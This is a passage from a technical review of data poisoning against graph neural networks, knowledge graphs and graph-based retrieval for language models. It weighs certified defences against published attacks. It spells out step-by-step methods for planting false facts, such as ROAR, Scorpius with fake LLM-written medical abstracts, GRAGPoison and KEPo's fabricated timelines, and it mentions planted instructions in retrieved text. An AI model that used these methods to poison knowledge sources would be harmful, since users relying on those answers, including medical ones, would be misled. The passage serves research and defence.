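Here $d$ is the number of groups that one change can affect. The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ gives an extra vote to any rival that would win a tie, since ties go to the class with the lower number. In the example, the right-hand side is 19 if "no" wins ties and 20 if "yes" does. If each injected node could affect five groups, the guarantee would cover only three nodes. Even a unanimous vote of $k$ models can't certify more than $k/2$ changes, so certifying more changes requires more groups.

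The proof requires that the same data always produce the same model, and that a new item never moves existing items to other groups. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns each item's identity into a group number, meets the second requirement.

This rule also applies to removing nodes, so an operator who has only the poisoned graph can still use it. If models trained on that graph vote 70 to 30, removing up to 19 fake nodes would not change the result, so an attacker who added 19 or fewer can't have caused it.

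### Dividing a graph into groups

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses voting to defend GNNs against evasion attacks. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to defend against poisoning, with a system called PGNNCert. Both systems can divide the graph in two ways.

Dividing by edge puts each edge in one group, and every group keeps all the nodes. A false edge then affects only one group, but a fake node with 50 edges could affect 50 groups. Dividing by node avoids this by treating each edge as two one-way edges and putting all of a node's outgoing edges in the same group. A fake node can then send messages in only one group, however many edges it has.

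For node classification, the budgets count the following changes:

| System | Attack | Division | What uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert | Evasion | By edge | Each edge added or deleted, and every edge of a node that the attacker adds, deletes or alters |
| AGNNCert | Evasion | By node | Each edge added or deleted, and each node added, deleted or altered |
| PGNNCert | Poisoning | By edge | The same as AGNNCert by edge |
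| PGNNCert | Poisoning | By node | Each edge added or deleted counts twice, and each node added, deleted or altered counts once |

AGNNCert trains a single model and applies it to each group's part of the graph. If an attacker has poisoned that model, all the votes could be wrong, and Li and Wang warn that their defence may not work against training-time attacks. PGNNCert trains a separate model for each group, but its guarantee excludes fake nodes with training labels, which every model would learn from. Gosch and colleagues argue that PGNNCert's guarantee against altered features doesn't hold for node classification, because every node appears in every group.

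AGNNCert achieved a certified accuracy of about 70% for 200 changes. Certified budgets for poisoning are much smaller. PGNNCert uses 50 groups by default for node classification, so it can cover at most 25 changes. With 60 groups, divided by node, it certified 58.8% of test nodes on Cora-ML for a budget of 25. By Li and colleagues' theorem, that budget covers only 12 edges because each edge counts twice, although they describe it as 25 edges and nodes in total.

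PGNNCert lowered a GCN's ordinary accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 83% or 85% on PubMed, depending on how it divided the graph. On Citeseer, accuracy rose by one percentage point.

The amount of computation grows with the number of groups. The largest test used AGNNCert on an Amazon graph of 2.4 million products and 62 million edges. With 80 groups, one round of training took 287 seconds instead of 3.2, and accuracy fell from 72% to 68%. With enough groups, some predictions remained certified against up to 50 changes.

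### When the groups have too few edges

Dividing the data works well for images. With 50,000 training images in 1,000 groups, Levine and Feizi's method certified 50% accuracy against 392 false labels. Citation graphs are much sparser. AGNNCert's budget of 200 needs at least 400 groups, which would leave about 21 of Cora-ML's 8,416 edges in each. Almost every node within a group would have no neighbours, so the model would have to classify it from its own features.

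The baseline for these guarantees is again a features-only model, which false edges can't affect. When Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code with 60 groups, divided by node, its certified accuracy was below this baseline on every dataset they tried. An operator worried about false edges would have done better to ignore the graph. The same is true for unlabelled fake nodes, which also can't affect a features-only model.

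ST-GPA tries to restore the structure that each group is missing. It trains a GNN on each group's few edges, uses it to predict the nodes' classes, and links pairs of nodes that are confidently predicted to share a class. It then trains a second GNN on the denser graph. The new edges depend only on data within the group, so a false edge still affects only one vote.

With 800 groups, ST-GPA can certify a prediction against up to 400 edge changes if the vote is unanimous. Even without an attack, its accuracy on Cora-ML was about 76%, compared with 79% for an undivided GCN and 74% for the features-only model, so using the graph added only about two percentage points. The graph can help more on PubMed, where the undivided GCN beat the features-only model by more than ten points.

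ST-GPA needs homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class. It is also slow on large graphs. At the lightest setting, each group took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML and 68 seconds on OGB-arXiv, so 800 groups would take about 25 minutes and 15 hours if run one after another. Its guarantee covers false edges and false labels but not injected nodes.

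### Guarantees for recommenders

*PORE* protects recommenders by training each voter on a random sample of users. On MovieLens-100K, the default is 100,000 recommenders, each trained on 200 of the 943 users. The system recommends the items that these recommenders choose most often. Its guarantee has the form

$$\min_{M' \in \mathcal{L}(M,e)} \big|I_u \cap T(M', u)\big| \ge r$$

where $M$ is the table of real ratings, $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$ is the set of tables that an attacker could produce by adding up to $e$ fake users, and $T(M',u)$ is the list recommended to user $u$. $I_u$ can be any set of items, such as the ones the user really likes. At least $r$ of them will be on the list. Each fake user may rate any number of items.

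A recommender whose sample contains no fake users is unaffected by the attack. About 79% of the samples are clean when there is one fake user, 49% when there are three, and 9% when there are ten.

The guarantee shrinks as the number of fake users grows. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested PORE on MovieLens-100K with ten recommendations per user. Without an attack, 20.3% of the recommended items were ones the user had chosen. The guaranteed minimum was 5.6% with three fake users and 1.5% with ten.

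PORE has little effect on ordinary accuracy. In its original tests with an item-based recommender, accuracy changed from 33.1% to 33.3% on MovieLens-100K and from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens-1M. Its main drawback is that it requires training many recommenders.

A more serious limitation is that PORE covers only untargeted attacks, whereas most attackers of recommenders want to promote particular items. If PORE guarantees that two good items stay on a list of ten, a promoted product could still take one of the other eight places, and PORE does not bound how many users might see it.

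### Deleting nodes and edges at random

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many random versions of the same graph. Lai and colleagues designed a form of it to defend against injected nodes. It deletes each node with probability $p_n$ and each edge with probability $p_e$, trains a model on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. For evasion, it trains one model and applies it to 100,000 random graphs.

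The budget is $\rho$ fake nodes with at most $\tau$ links each. The chance that a random graph contains none of the attacker's links is

$$\tilde{p} = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e\,p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}$$

A fake node has no influence if the process deletes it, which accounts for the first term. Otherwise, each of its links must disappear, either directly or because the node at the other end does. If the top two classes get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the result holds when

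$$\tilde{p}\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$$

The left-hand side can't exceed $2\tilde{p}$, so a certificate is possible only if more than half of the random graphs are free of the attacker's links.

This requires heavy deletion. With $p_n = 0.9$, $p_e = 0.8$ and five links per fake node, $\tilde{p}$ is 0.91 for ten fake nodes, so a lead of about ten percentage points is enough. For 50 fake nodes, $\tilde{p}$ falls to 0.62 and the lead must be about 62 points. But each model trains on only about a tenth of the nodes. At these settings, accuracy on Cora-ML without an attack was 57.1%, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary GCN.

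With heavier deletion, certified accuracy was 31.1% for ten fake nodes and 0.8% for 50. When Lai and colleagues injected 50 nodes using an attack with HAO, actual accuracy was still 54.3%. Lighter deletion gave 80.8% accuracy under the same attack, but none of those predictions had a certificate. The setting with the best guarantee was therefore much less accurate under this attack, although the attack was not designed to defeat smoothing.

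A second version, which ignores votes for nodes left without links, had better reported results. It certified 53.3% of Cora-ML nodes against ten fake nodes, with an ordinary accuracy of 78.4%. But at the stated settings, $\tilde{p}$ falls below one half at 19 fake nodes, and the paper still reports 30% certified accuracy at 30 fake nodes. Most of the random graphs would contain the attacker's links at that point, so it is hard to see how a guarantee for any base model could hold, and these higher figures need checking.

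Smoothing certificates also have a small chance of error, because they estimate vote shares from samples. Lai and colleagues set this chance at 1%. Reducing sampling error takes many runs. In Li and Wang's evasion tests on PubMed, certification took almost 17 hours with smoothing and about 45 seconds with AGNNCert.

### Solving for the worst case

Voting and smoothing both weaken the model by training it on fragments. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses one model trained on the whole graph. Its method, QPCert, tries to solve the attacker's two-level problem directly.

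This becomes feasible when the network's layers are extremely wide, because training is then much simpler to describe. The network's behaviour depends on a table called the neural tangent kernel, whose entry $Q_{ij}$ measures how strongly training on node $j$ affects the prediction for node $i$. With a suitable loss function, the wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier with well-understood mathematics. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for a test node $t$ is the sign of

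$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives it. QPCert then works as follows:

1. Replace the training process with the equations that the final weights $\alpha_i$ must satisfy. This turns the two-level problem into one level.
2. Calculate how far the attacker's changes could move each entry of $Q$.
3. Rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and all the relationships are linear. Standard software can solve such programs.
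4. Find the lowest support for the original class that any permitted attack could produce. If it is still positive, the prediction is certified.

The budget covers changes to the features of a chosen set of nodes, as long as each node's features move no more than a fixed distance. It also covers backdoors that alter features in both training and test data. It doesn't cover added nodes or edges, so the guarantee doesn't apply to most of the attacks described so far.

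The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and for very wide ones it holds with high probability. The program also needs two binary variables per labelled node, which makes large training sets difficult to use. Gosch and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that an extension to false labels can handle only 100 to 200 training labels.

### Guaranteed budgets compared with real attacks

The table compares these guarantees with budgets from attacks described earlier:

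| Attack | Largest budget with a reported guarantee | Budget in published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| False edges against one node, Cora-ML or Cora | 25 edges (PGNNCert by edge) | 1 to 5 edges |
| False edges against the whole graph, Cora-ML | 25 edges (PGNNCert by edge) | About 399 edges |
| Injected nodes, Cora-ML or Cora | 50 nodes, but with only 0.8% certified accuracy (smoothing); 25 unlabelled nodes, with 58.8% (PGNNCert by node) | About 27 to 135 nodes |
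| Fake users, MovieLens-100K | 10 users, with 1.5% guaranteed precision (PORE) | 9 to 47 users |
| Evasion on a graph of 2.4 million products | 50 changes (AGNNCert) | More than a million edges |

ST-GPA is missing from the table because its limit of 400 edges applies only to unanimous votes. The existing guarantees cover many attacks on a single node, but most attacks on a whole graph exceed them.

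The comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall for whole-graph attacks. These certificates check each node separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of changes for every target, but a real attacker has to choose one set that works against all of them. Lai and colleagues suggest certifying many predictions together, which could give larger guarantees because it accounts for this constraint.

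## What happens when false facts are written directly into a knowledge graph?

Each edge in a knowledge graph is a statement, so an attacker who can add edges can add false statements. Some systems will look up these statements and repeat them. Others learn from the graph as a whole, so a false statement can also change their conclusions about facts the attacker never touched.

### Scoring facts by position

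Knowledge graphs are always incomplete, so operators train models to estimate which missing facts are likely to be true. A knowledge graph embedding gives every entity and every relation a list of numbers, and a scoring function turns the three lists in a triple into a measure of plausibility. In TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, a relation is a movement from the subject's position to the object's:

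$$f(s, r, o) = -\|e_s + e_r - e_o\|$$

Training raises the scores of triples in the graph and lowers those of corrupted copies, in which another entity replaces the subject or object. To complete a fact, the model ranks every entity by the score of the triple it would form.

*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fraud-detection graph of people and bank accounts. The model predicts that Sam is allied with Joe, and an attacker wants to hide the alliance. Suppose that the embeddings have two dimensions, Sam is at (1, 1), and the movement for "allied with" is (2, 0). The model then expects Sam's ally to be at (3, 1). Joe, at (3, 0.8), is 0.2 away from that point and scores −0.2. Ann, at (3, 1.8), is 0.8 away and scores −0.8, so Joe ranks first.

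Sam's position depends on the facts about him. If everyone else's position stays fixed and training minimises squared distances, Sam ends up at the average of the points that would fit each fact exactly. Say the graph has two true facts about him, and both fit at (1, 1). The attacker adds a false fact, linking Sam to some account, that would fit at (1, 4). Sam moves to

$$\left(\frac{1+1+1}{3},\; \frac{1+1+4}{3}\right) = (1, 2)$$

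The model's predicted position for his ally is now (3, 2). Joe's score falls to −1.2 and Ann's rises to −0.2, although neither of them appears in the false fact.

With 20 true facts about Sam, one false fact would move him only to (1, 1.14), and Joe would stay ahead. The attacker would need three such facts to put Ann first. (Real training moves the other entities too, so this is only a rough picture.)

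### Choosing which facts to add

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, choose false facts in two steps. They first find the direction in which moving the subject would lower the target fact's score fastest:

$$\epsilon^* = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial f(s, r, o)}{\partial e_s}$$

In the example, this direction is straight up. They then give each candidate fact $(s, r', o')$ the score

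$$\eta = \lambda_2\, f(e_s + \epsilon^*, r', o') - \lambda_3\, f(e_s, r', o')$$

where $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are adjustable weights. A good candidate would fit well if the subject were at the new position and fits badly at the old one. With both weights and the step equal to 1, the false account fact scores −2 − (−3) = 1. A fact that would fit at (4, 1) scores about −0.16, because it pulls Sam sideways.

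Zhang and colleagues move entities rather than relations because relations are much harder to move. Freebase, a public knowledge graph, had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types, so each relation's position depends on a huge number of facts.

Tests of the attack used 100 target facts from each of two datasets: FB15K, taken from Freebase, and WN18, taken from the dictionary database WordNet. On FB15K, adding eight facts per target reduced the share of correct entities that TransE ranked in its top ten from 49% to 42%. On WN18, where entities have fewer facts, adding six reduced it from 70% to 53%. Random additions reduced it only to 46% on FB15K and 68% on WN18. Deleting facts was far more effective. One well-chosen deletion per target reduced the share on WN18 to 26%.

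Zhang and colleagues also tried adding facts about the target's neighbours, which an operator would find harder to trace. On FB15K, 60 such facts lowered the top-ten share by only two percentage points. Random deletions in the same experiments raised it by five points, so a two-point change could easily be noise.

Bhardwaj and colleagues start from a different question, namely which existing fact the prediction depends on most. The exact answer would require deleting each fact in turn and retraining. An influence function estimates it instead:

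$$\phi(z, x) = g(z)^{T} H^{-1} g(x)$$

Here $z$ is the target fact, $x$ is an existing fact, $g$ is the gradient of the training loss for a fact, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A large value means that deleting $x$ should lower the score of $z$. An attacker who can only add facts copies the most influential one and replaces one of its entities with the least similar entity available. If the prediction about Sam depended on his holding account A, the attacker would add the false fact that he also holds the entity least similar to account A. Comparing the embeddings of facts identified influential ones about as well as the influence function did, with much less computation.

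The attacker in these tests had full access to the model and could make one change per target. The targets were 100 facts that the model had ranked first, so the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank) started at 1.00. On WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, adding one fact per target lowered it to 0.89 for the embedding model DistMult, while deleting one lowered it to 0.25. Against TransE, the best addition lowered it to 0.77, which was no better than adding a random fact about the same entities (0.76).

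On FB15k-237, the revised Freebase dataset, the best addition lowered DistMult's score to 0.61, compared with 0.66 for a random fact added anywhere in the graph. Most of the fall probably comes from retraining, since some facts that happened to rank first in one run will rank lower in the next.

### Misleading multi-step queries

Many useful questions can only be answered by combining several facts. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, give the example of a security analyst who asks how to mitigate malware that targets the BusyBox software and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system starts at BusyBox and at the attack type, follows the relevant relation from each, finds the malware that appears in both results, and then follows another relation to the mitigation. It uses embeddings for these steps, so it can answer even when the graph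 is missing some facts.

Their attack, ROAR, makes every query that contains a chosen pattern return a chosen answer $a^*$:

1. The attacker builds a surrogate system from a partial copy of the graph.
2. The attacker adjusts the embeddings of the entities in the pattern, and of their neighbours, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \in Q^*}\,\Delta\big(\psi(q), \phi_{a^*}\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{q \notin Q^*}\,\Delta\big(\psi(q), \phi_{[q]}\big)$$

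3. The attacker looks for facts that would push the real embeddings towards these values. Each must be of a plausible type, such as an attack linked to a piece of malware.
4. The attacker adds the facts that fit best, 100 by default.

$Q^*$ is the set of queries with the pattern, $\psi(q)$ is the position that the system computes for query $q$, $\phi_{a^*}$ and $\phi_{[q]}$ are the positions of the attacker's chosen answer and the correct answer, and $\Delta$ is distance. The second term keeps other queries working so that nobody notices the attack.

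ROAR can also use what Xi and colleagues call bait evidence. For instance, a malware author adds an extra behaviour to the program, and the analyst includes it in the query. This changes the query rather than the graph, so it isn't graph poisoning.

The tests used a cybersecurity graph of about a million facts and a medical graph of 5.6 million. The attacker's copies contained 70% and 50% of those facts. The table gives the share of target queries for which the attacker's answer appeared in the top five:

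| Query | No attack | 100 false facts | False facts and bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity: mitigation | 4% | 59% | 72% |
| Medicine: diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 52% |
| Medicine: treatment | 10% | 86% | 97% |

The false facts lowered top-five accuracy on other queries by at most two percentage points. Xi and colleagues' headline success rate of 97% comes from the last column, so it requires influence over the question as well as the graph. It also covers only one case, in which queries mentioning a sore throat returned throat lozenges. That answer is plausible, but the method can also produce absurd ones. On a Freebase graph, false facts alone put *The Communist Manifesto* in the top five for 62% of queries built around the entity "Doctor of Medicine", up from zero.

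Poisoning worked much better when the surrogate closely matched the real system. When the attacker used a different type of embedding than the real system, false facts raised the rate for vulnerability queries by 14 percentage points instead of 50, and for treatment queries by 50 instead of 76. Queries with more separate conditions were harder to mislead, because each true condition still constrains the answer.

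Xi and colleagues tried removing the facts that fit the embeddings worst. Removing 30% of the cybersecurity graph weakened the attack but also cut top-five accuracy on ordinary vulnerability queries from 100% to 72%. Many true facts evidently fit the embeddings as poorly as the false ones.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

An attacker who can't edit a medical knowledge graph may still be able to publish something that its builders will read. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, using a graph that software had extracted from 3,818,528 paper abstracts. The graph contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

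They first gave the attacker write access. Adding one link between a drug and a disease raised the share of drugs that ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, and 48.2% ranked first. A single link has such a large effect because the model trains on the same claim that the user later asks about. Zhang and colleagues had the harder task of lowering a fact's score by adding other facts.

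Next they tested whether text could produce such a link. They took real abstracts, swapped in the names of an unconnected drug and disease, and ran four extraction programs on the altered abstracts. The programs labeled at least 30% of the pairs as related.

The full attack, Scorpius, first picks a missing link that would promote the drug without looking suspicious. This may not be the direct link from drug to disease. ChatGPT then writes an abstract that implies the link, and a biomedical language model rewrites it so that it reads well and the extraction software still finds the relation. Adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs.

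Rare and new drugs were easier to promote. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than an equally large graph built from peer-reviewed papers. Promoting a drug for every disease at once was much harder. Yang and colleagues built a filter for suspicious links, which largely blocked the attack at its strictest setting but removed many real links. A filter based on GPT-4, since superseded by much stronger models, let 78.2% of the malicious abstracts through at a strict setting.

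Yang and colleagues added the fake abstracts only to their own copy of the collection, so their result doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a fake paper accepted, which is small for a preprint. They measured a drug's rank, and a researcher would presumably check the evidence before acting on that rank. The risk is greater where software uses the graph without human supervision. For example, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes how Alber and colleagues used biomedical knowledge graphs to catch false medical claims by language models. A false link in such a graph could let the matching false claim through.

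### False triples as evidence for a language model

When a language model retrieves triples, the attacker has to make it retrieve a false triple and then use it in its answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked four such systems in *RAG Safety*. RoG and GCR retrieve chains of facts, while G-retriever and SubgraphRAG retrieve small pieces of the graph.

For each question, the attacker uses GPT-4 to generate five wrong but plausible answers that exist in the graph. A second model, trained on knowledge graphs, predicts the chain of relations that leads to an answer. The attacker follows this chain to its last step and adds a triple that ends at a wrong answer. One question was which languages people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The true chain runs from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish, and the attacker added triples linking Chile to Italian, French and Dutch,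 among others. After the attack, RoG answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

The attacker could add up to 20 triples per question, to a portion of Freebase that averaged about 4,200. The results below are for two sets of questions, WebQSP and the harder CWQ:

| System | Top answer correct, WebQSP: before → after | Top answer was the attacker's, WebQSP | Top answer was the attacker's, CWQ |
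|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 79.6% → 48.5% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| GCR | 78.5% → 69.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.7% → 66.2% | 18.9% | 29.0% |
| G-retriever | 64.5% → 59.6% | 15.0% | not tested |

The last two columns overstate the harm. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG put an attacker's answer first for 29% of questions, but the share it answered correctly fell only from 53.9% to 46.3%. It would probably have answered most of that 29% incorrectly even without the attack.

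The retrieval step seems to be the main cause of RoG's poor result, although Zhao and colleagues attribute it to RoG's use of a specialised model to write its answers. The attacker predicted the chains with the same specialised model that RoG uses to plan its retrieval, so the false triples were exactly where RoG would look. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write RoG's answers instead, the share with a correct top answer still fell by almost half, from 61.4% to 32.5%. An attacker who had to guess how RoG plans its retrieval might do no better against it than against the other three systems.

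The systems retrieved false triples much more often than they used them. In RoG and SubgraphRAG, at least one false triple reached the language model for over 90% of attacked questions. SubgraphRAG gave an attacker's answer for only about half of the CWQ questions where it had retrieved a false triple. In the Bachelet example, RoG also retrieved Dutch and Portuguese but left them out of its answer.

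Zhao and colleagues suggest that the language models reject some false triples because the triples conflict with what the models learned in training. If so, this protection would be weaker for a company's private data, which the models were not trained on. The answering models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at detecting false public facts, but they would have the same problem with private ones.

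### What the attacker has to be able to write

| Attack | What the attacker adds | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 or 8 triples about the target's entities | The graph and its embeddings |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 1 triple about the target's entities | The graph, the model and its embeddings |
| ROAR | 100 triples of plausible types | 50% or 70% of the graph, and the type of embedding |
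| Scorpius | 1 abstract | The graph, and example sentences that yield each relation |
| *RAG Safety* | Up to 20 triples per question, with no new entities or relations | The graph and the question, but not the system |

Yang and colleagues object that attackers can't edit real knowledge graphs directly, which is fair for a curated drug database but not for Wikidata, which the public can edit. Zhao and colleagues chose their rules for such graphs, where adding a fact often takes fewer permissions than deleting one. But they inserted the triples into prepared extracts of Freebase, so they didn't test whether other editors would have removed them first. Write access also matters for AI agents. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks on the knowledge graphs that agents reason from.

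In the Scorpius tests, inserting a link directly into the graph was only slightly more effective than a well-written abstract at promoting a drug for a single disease, but it was clearly more effective at promoting a drug for all diseases at once.

Poisoning a graph through text can be harder when a language model builds the graph. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested an attacker who could only contribute documents to a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With five passages per target, ordinary text poisoning produced the attacker's value for 33 of 150 targets. Poisoning aimed at the graph, in the style of GRAGPoison, did so for 22.

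## How does poisoned text corrupt a graph built by a language model?

In most studies, poisoned text written for ordinary RAG did less damage to graph-based systems than attacks aimed at the graph, though the building-rules test was an exception. Such text often fails because the language model extracts little from it, or because the retriever favours well-connected entities.

### Why ordinary poison gets weaker

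*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack that most of this research uses for comparison. One part of each poisoned passage resembles the question, so that the retriever picks the passage, and the other supports the attacker's answer. Ordinary RAG gives the language model the whole passage. Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 88.4% of the time against ordinary RAG and 57.6% against GraphRAG on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts.

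Suppose a company called Acme is based in Lyon, and an attacker wants the system to answer Oslo. The part of the attacker's passage that repeats the question states no fact, so the extraction step extracts nothing from it. The rest yields one triple, (Acme, based in, Oslo). The real documents also link Lyon to Acme's founder, factory and history, while Oslo has a single link. Because the summariser starts with the best-connected nodes, it may run out of room before it gets to Oslo. Even if the summary includes Oslo, it also includes several facts that point to Lyon.

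*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation. It adds that poisoned passages often form small communities cut off from the real ones, and that the retriever ranks these small communities low.

They also argue that hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore the user's question, shouldn't get into the graph because they contain no entities or relations. The evidence for this is mixed. In *LogicPoison*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested planted instructions on GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini and the 2Wiki question set. The system answered 80.4% of questions wrongly, compared with 15.6% under a naive attack that had little effect. The researchers think the instructions disrupt the language model while it extracts triples, so they can do harm without becoming part of the graph.

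### Poisoning a relation that many questions share

PoisonedRAG needs separate passages for every question. Liang and colleagues' attack, GRAGPoison, takes advantage of the fact that different questions often depend on the same edge. If $Q$ is the set of questions to attack and $Q_r$ is the set of questions that depend on relation $r$, the attacker wants the smallest set of relations $S$ that covers them all:

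$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigcup_{r \in S} Q_r = Q$$

This is the set-cover problem. Solving it exactly can take a very long time, but repeatedly picking the relation that covers the most remaining questions usually works well. Suppose one false relation supports questions 1 to 4, a second supports 3 to 5, and a third supports 5 and 6. This method picks the first and then the third, so two false relations cover all six questions.

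Liang and colleagues illustrate the attack with the Stuxnet malware, which uses DLL injection. Advice on detecting or blocking Stuxnet may depend on that fact. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker works out which relations the target questions depend on. A black-box attacker can't look these up in the graph and has to infer them from the questions.
2. The attacker adds text with a competing relation, which links Stuxnet to a different technique.
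3. The attacker adds supporting entities and relations around the false technique, so that it is no longer a node with a single link.
4. The attacker presents all this as a coherent passage.

A system that follows the false link will recommend countermeasures for the wrong technique. The third step gives the false answer connections of its own, which Oslo lacked in the Acme example.

Liang and colleagues report success rates of up to 98%. GRAGPoison also needs less text than PoisonedRAG, but the saving is modest. With GPT-4o, the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) per question was:

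| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 148.3 | 122.3 | 18% |
| Geographic | 154.2 | 104.7 | 32% |
| Medical | 164.8 | 133.0 | 19% |
| Cyber | 138.4 | 116.5 | 16% |

Liang and colleagues highlight that GRAGPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG on the most favourable dataset, which is a saving of 32%. The saving is probably small because the supporting facts take up much of the text saved by sharing relations.

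### Presenting the falsehood as news

GRAGPoison's false relation still contradicts a true one, and the language model may receive both. KEPo, an attack by Chen and colleagues, is meant to remove the contradiction by adding text that describes the true answer as formerly right but since replaced.

The attacker can query the system and add text to sources it might index, but can't see the graph or the documents. For each question, the attack works like this:

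1. Ask the system the question and note its true answer.
2. Find or guess a date for that answer.
3. Write a false fact that supports the attacker's answer, and give it a later date and an authoritative source.
4. Write a transition that explains how the true fact gave way to the false one.
5. Write an earlier background that leads up to the true fact, and join all the parts in order of time.

In one example, the question is how doctors diagnose rectal cancer and monitor patients afterwards. The correct answer includes MRI and colonoscopy. The poisoned text describes both as standard practice, then cites an invented 2024 report favouring PET scans and genetic profiling. Because the text names the real methods, nodes created from it can merge with the existing nodes for those methods, and a search for them can also retrieve the false claim.

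Chen and colleagues explain the attack's success with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is lower when a text $Y$ is less surprising to someone who already knows $X$:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

$|Y|$ is the length of $Y$ in tokens. They derive that the false fact and its transition together have a lower perplexity than the false fact alone. But much of the reduction comes from the extra length. If a false statement has a perplexity of 16, doubling the length of the text without changing its total probability lowers the perplexity to 4. The derivation also assumes that the false fact is almost certain given the transition. GraphRAG doesn't calculate perplexity when it builds or searches its graph, so any effect on retrieval would have to be indirect.

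The experiments are better evidence. They covered three sets of questions: MuSiQue, Graph-Story (about little-known older fiction) and Graph-Medical (about cancer guidelines). An attack counted as successful if the system's answer supported the attacker's. The success rates below are averages over the three sets. Local search starts from entities that match the question, and global search starts from the community summaries.

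| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

LightRAG is a lighter system that combines graph search with ordinary text search, and HippoRAG 2 is a graph system designed to work like a long-term memory. The three attacks were equally effective against ordinary RAG, so KEPo had an advantage only against systems that use a graph.

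GraphRAG's global search was harder to poison because one passage has little influence on the summary of a large community. On MuSiQue, no attack against it succeeded more than 11% of the time.

KEPo's lead over GRAGPoison also depended on the documents. In GraphRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63.2% of the medical questions and GRAGPoison on 28.7%. On MuSiQue, the only dataset that Liang and colleagues had also used, the rates were 83.2% and 80.2%.

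These results do not closely replicate GRAGPoison. Its code wasn't public, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper. They gave it one poisoned text per target, compared with five for PoisonedRAG, and one text may not have room for the supporting facts that GRAGPoison relies on. They also used nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of GraphRAG, and their GPT-4o judge rejected answers that contained the attacker's answer alongside conflicting statements.

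KEPo's timeline accounts for most of its advantage over PoisonedRAG. In tests on Graph-Story with LightRAG, removing the transition from the true fact to the false one lowered KEPo's local-search success rate from 63.3% to 46.5%. Removing only the path leading up to the true fact lowered it to 45.4%, and removing both lowered it to 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8%.

Poisoned text can succeed without ranking first. In LightRAG's local search on the medical questions, KEPo's text was the top result only 4.9% of the time and among the top ten 69.1% of the time. The attack succeeded on 57.4% of those questions, so the model often based its answer on the poisoned text rather than on evidence that ranked higher. This would make sense if the model treats the latest statement as current, which is usually reasonable for a series of dated facts.

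A more capable answering model gave no clear protection. On Graph-Story, KEPo's local-search success rate was 62.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 64.0% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models may be less likely to accept a source they can't confirm, but they would still have to handle facts that were once true but have gone out of date. The attacker also doesn't need a strong model. When Qwen3-14B wrote the poisoned text instead of GPT-4o, the success rate fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%.

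Chen and colleagues designed KEPo-Multi for attackers with several targets. It finds poisoned texts with similar target answers and adds made-up relations between their best-connected entities, so that the texts form one larger community. This raised the average success rate only slightly, from 72.2% to 73.1% in GraphRAG's local search and from 31.7% to 33.1% in global search.

### Editing text that is already there

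GRAGPoison and KEPo both add documents. Wen and colleagues designed two attacks that change existing ones.

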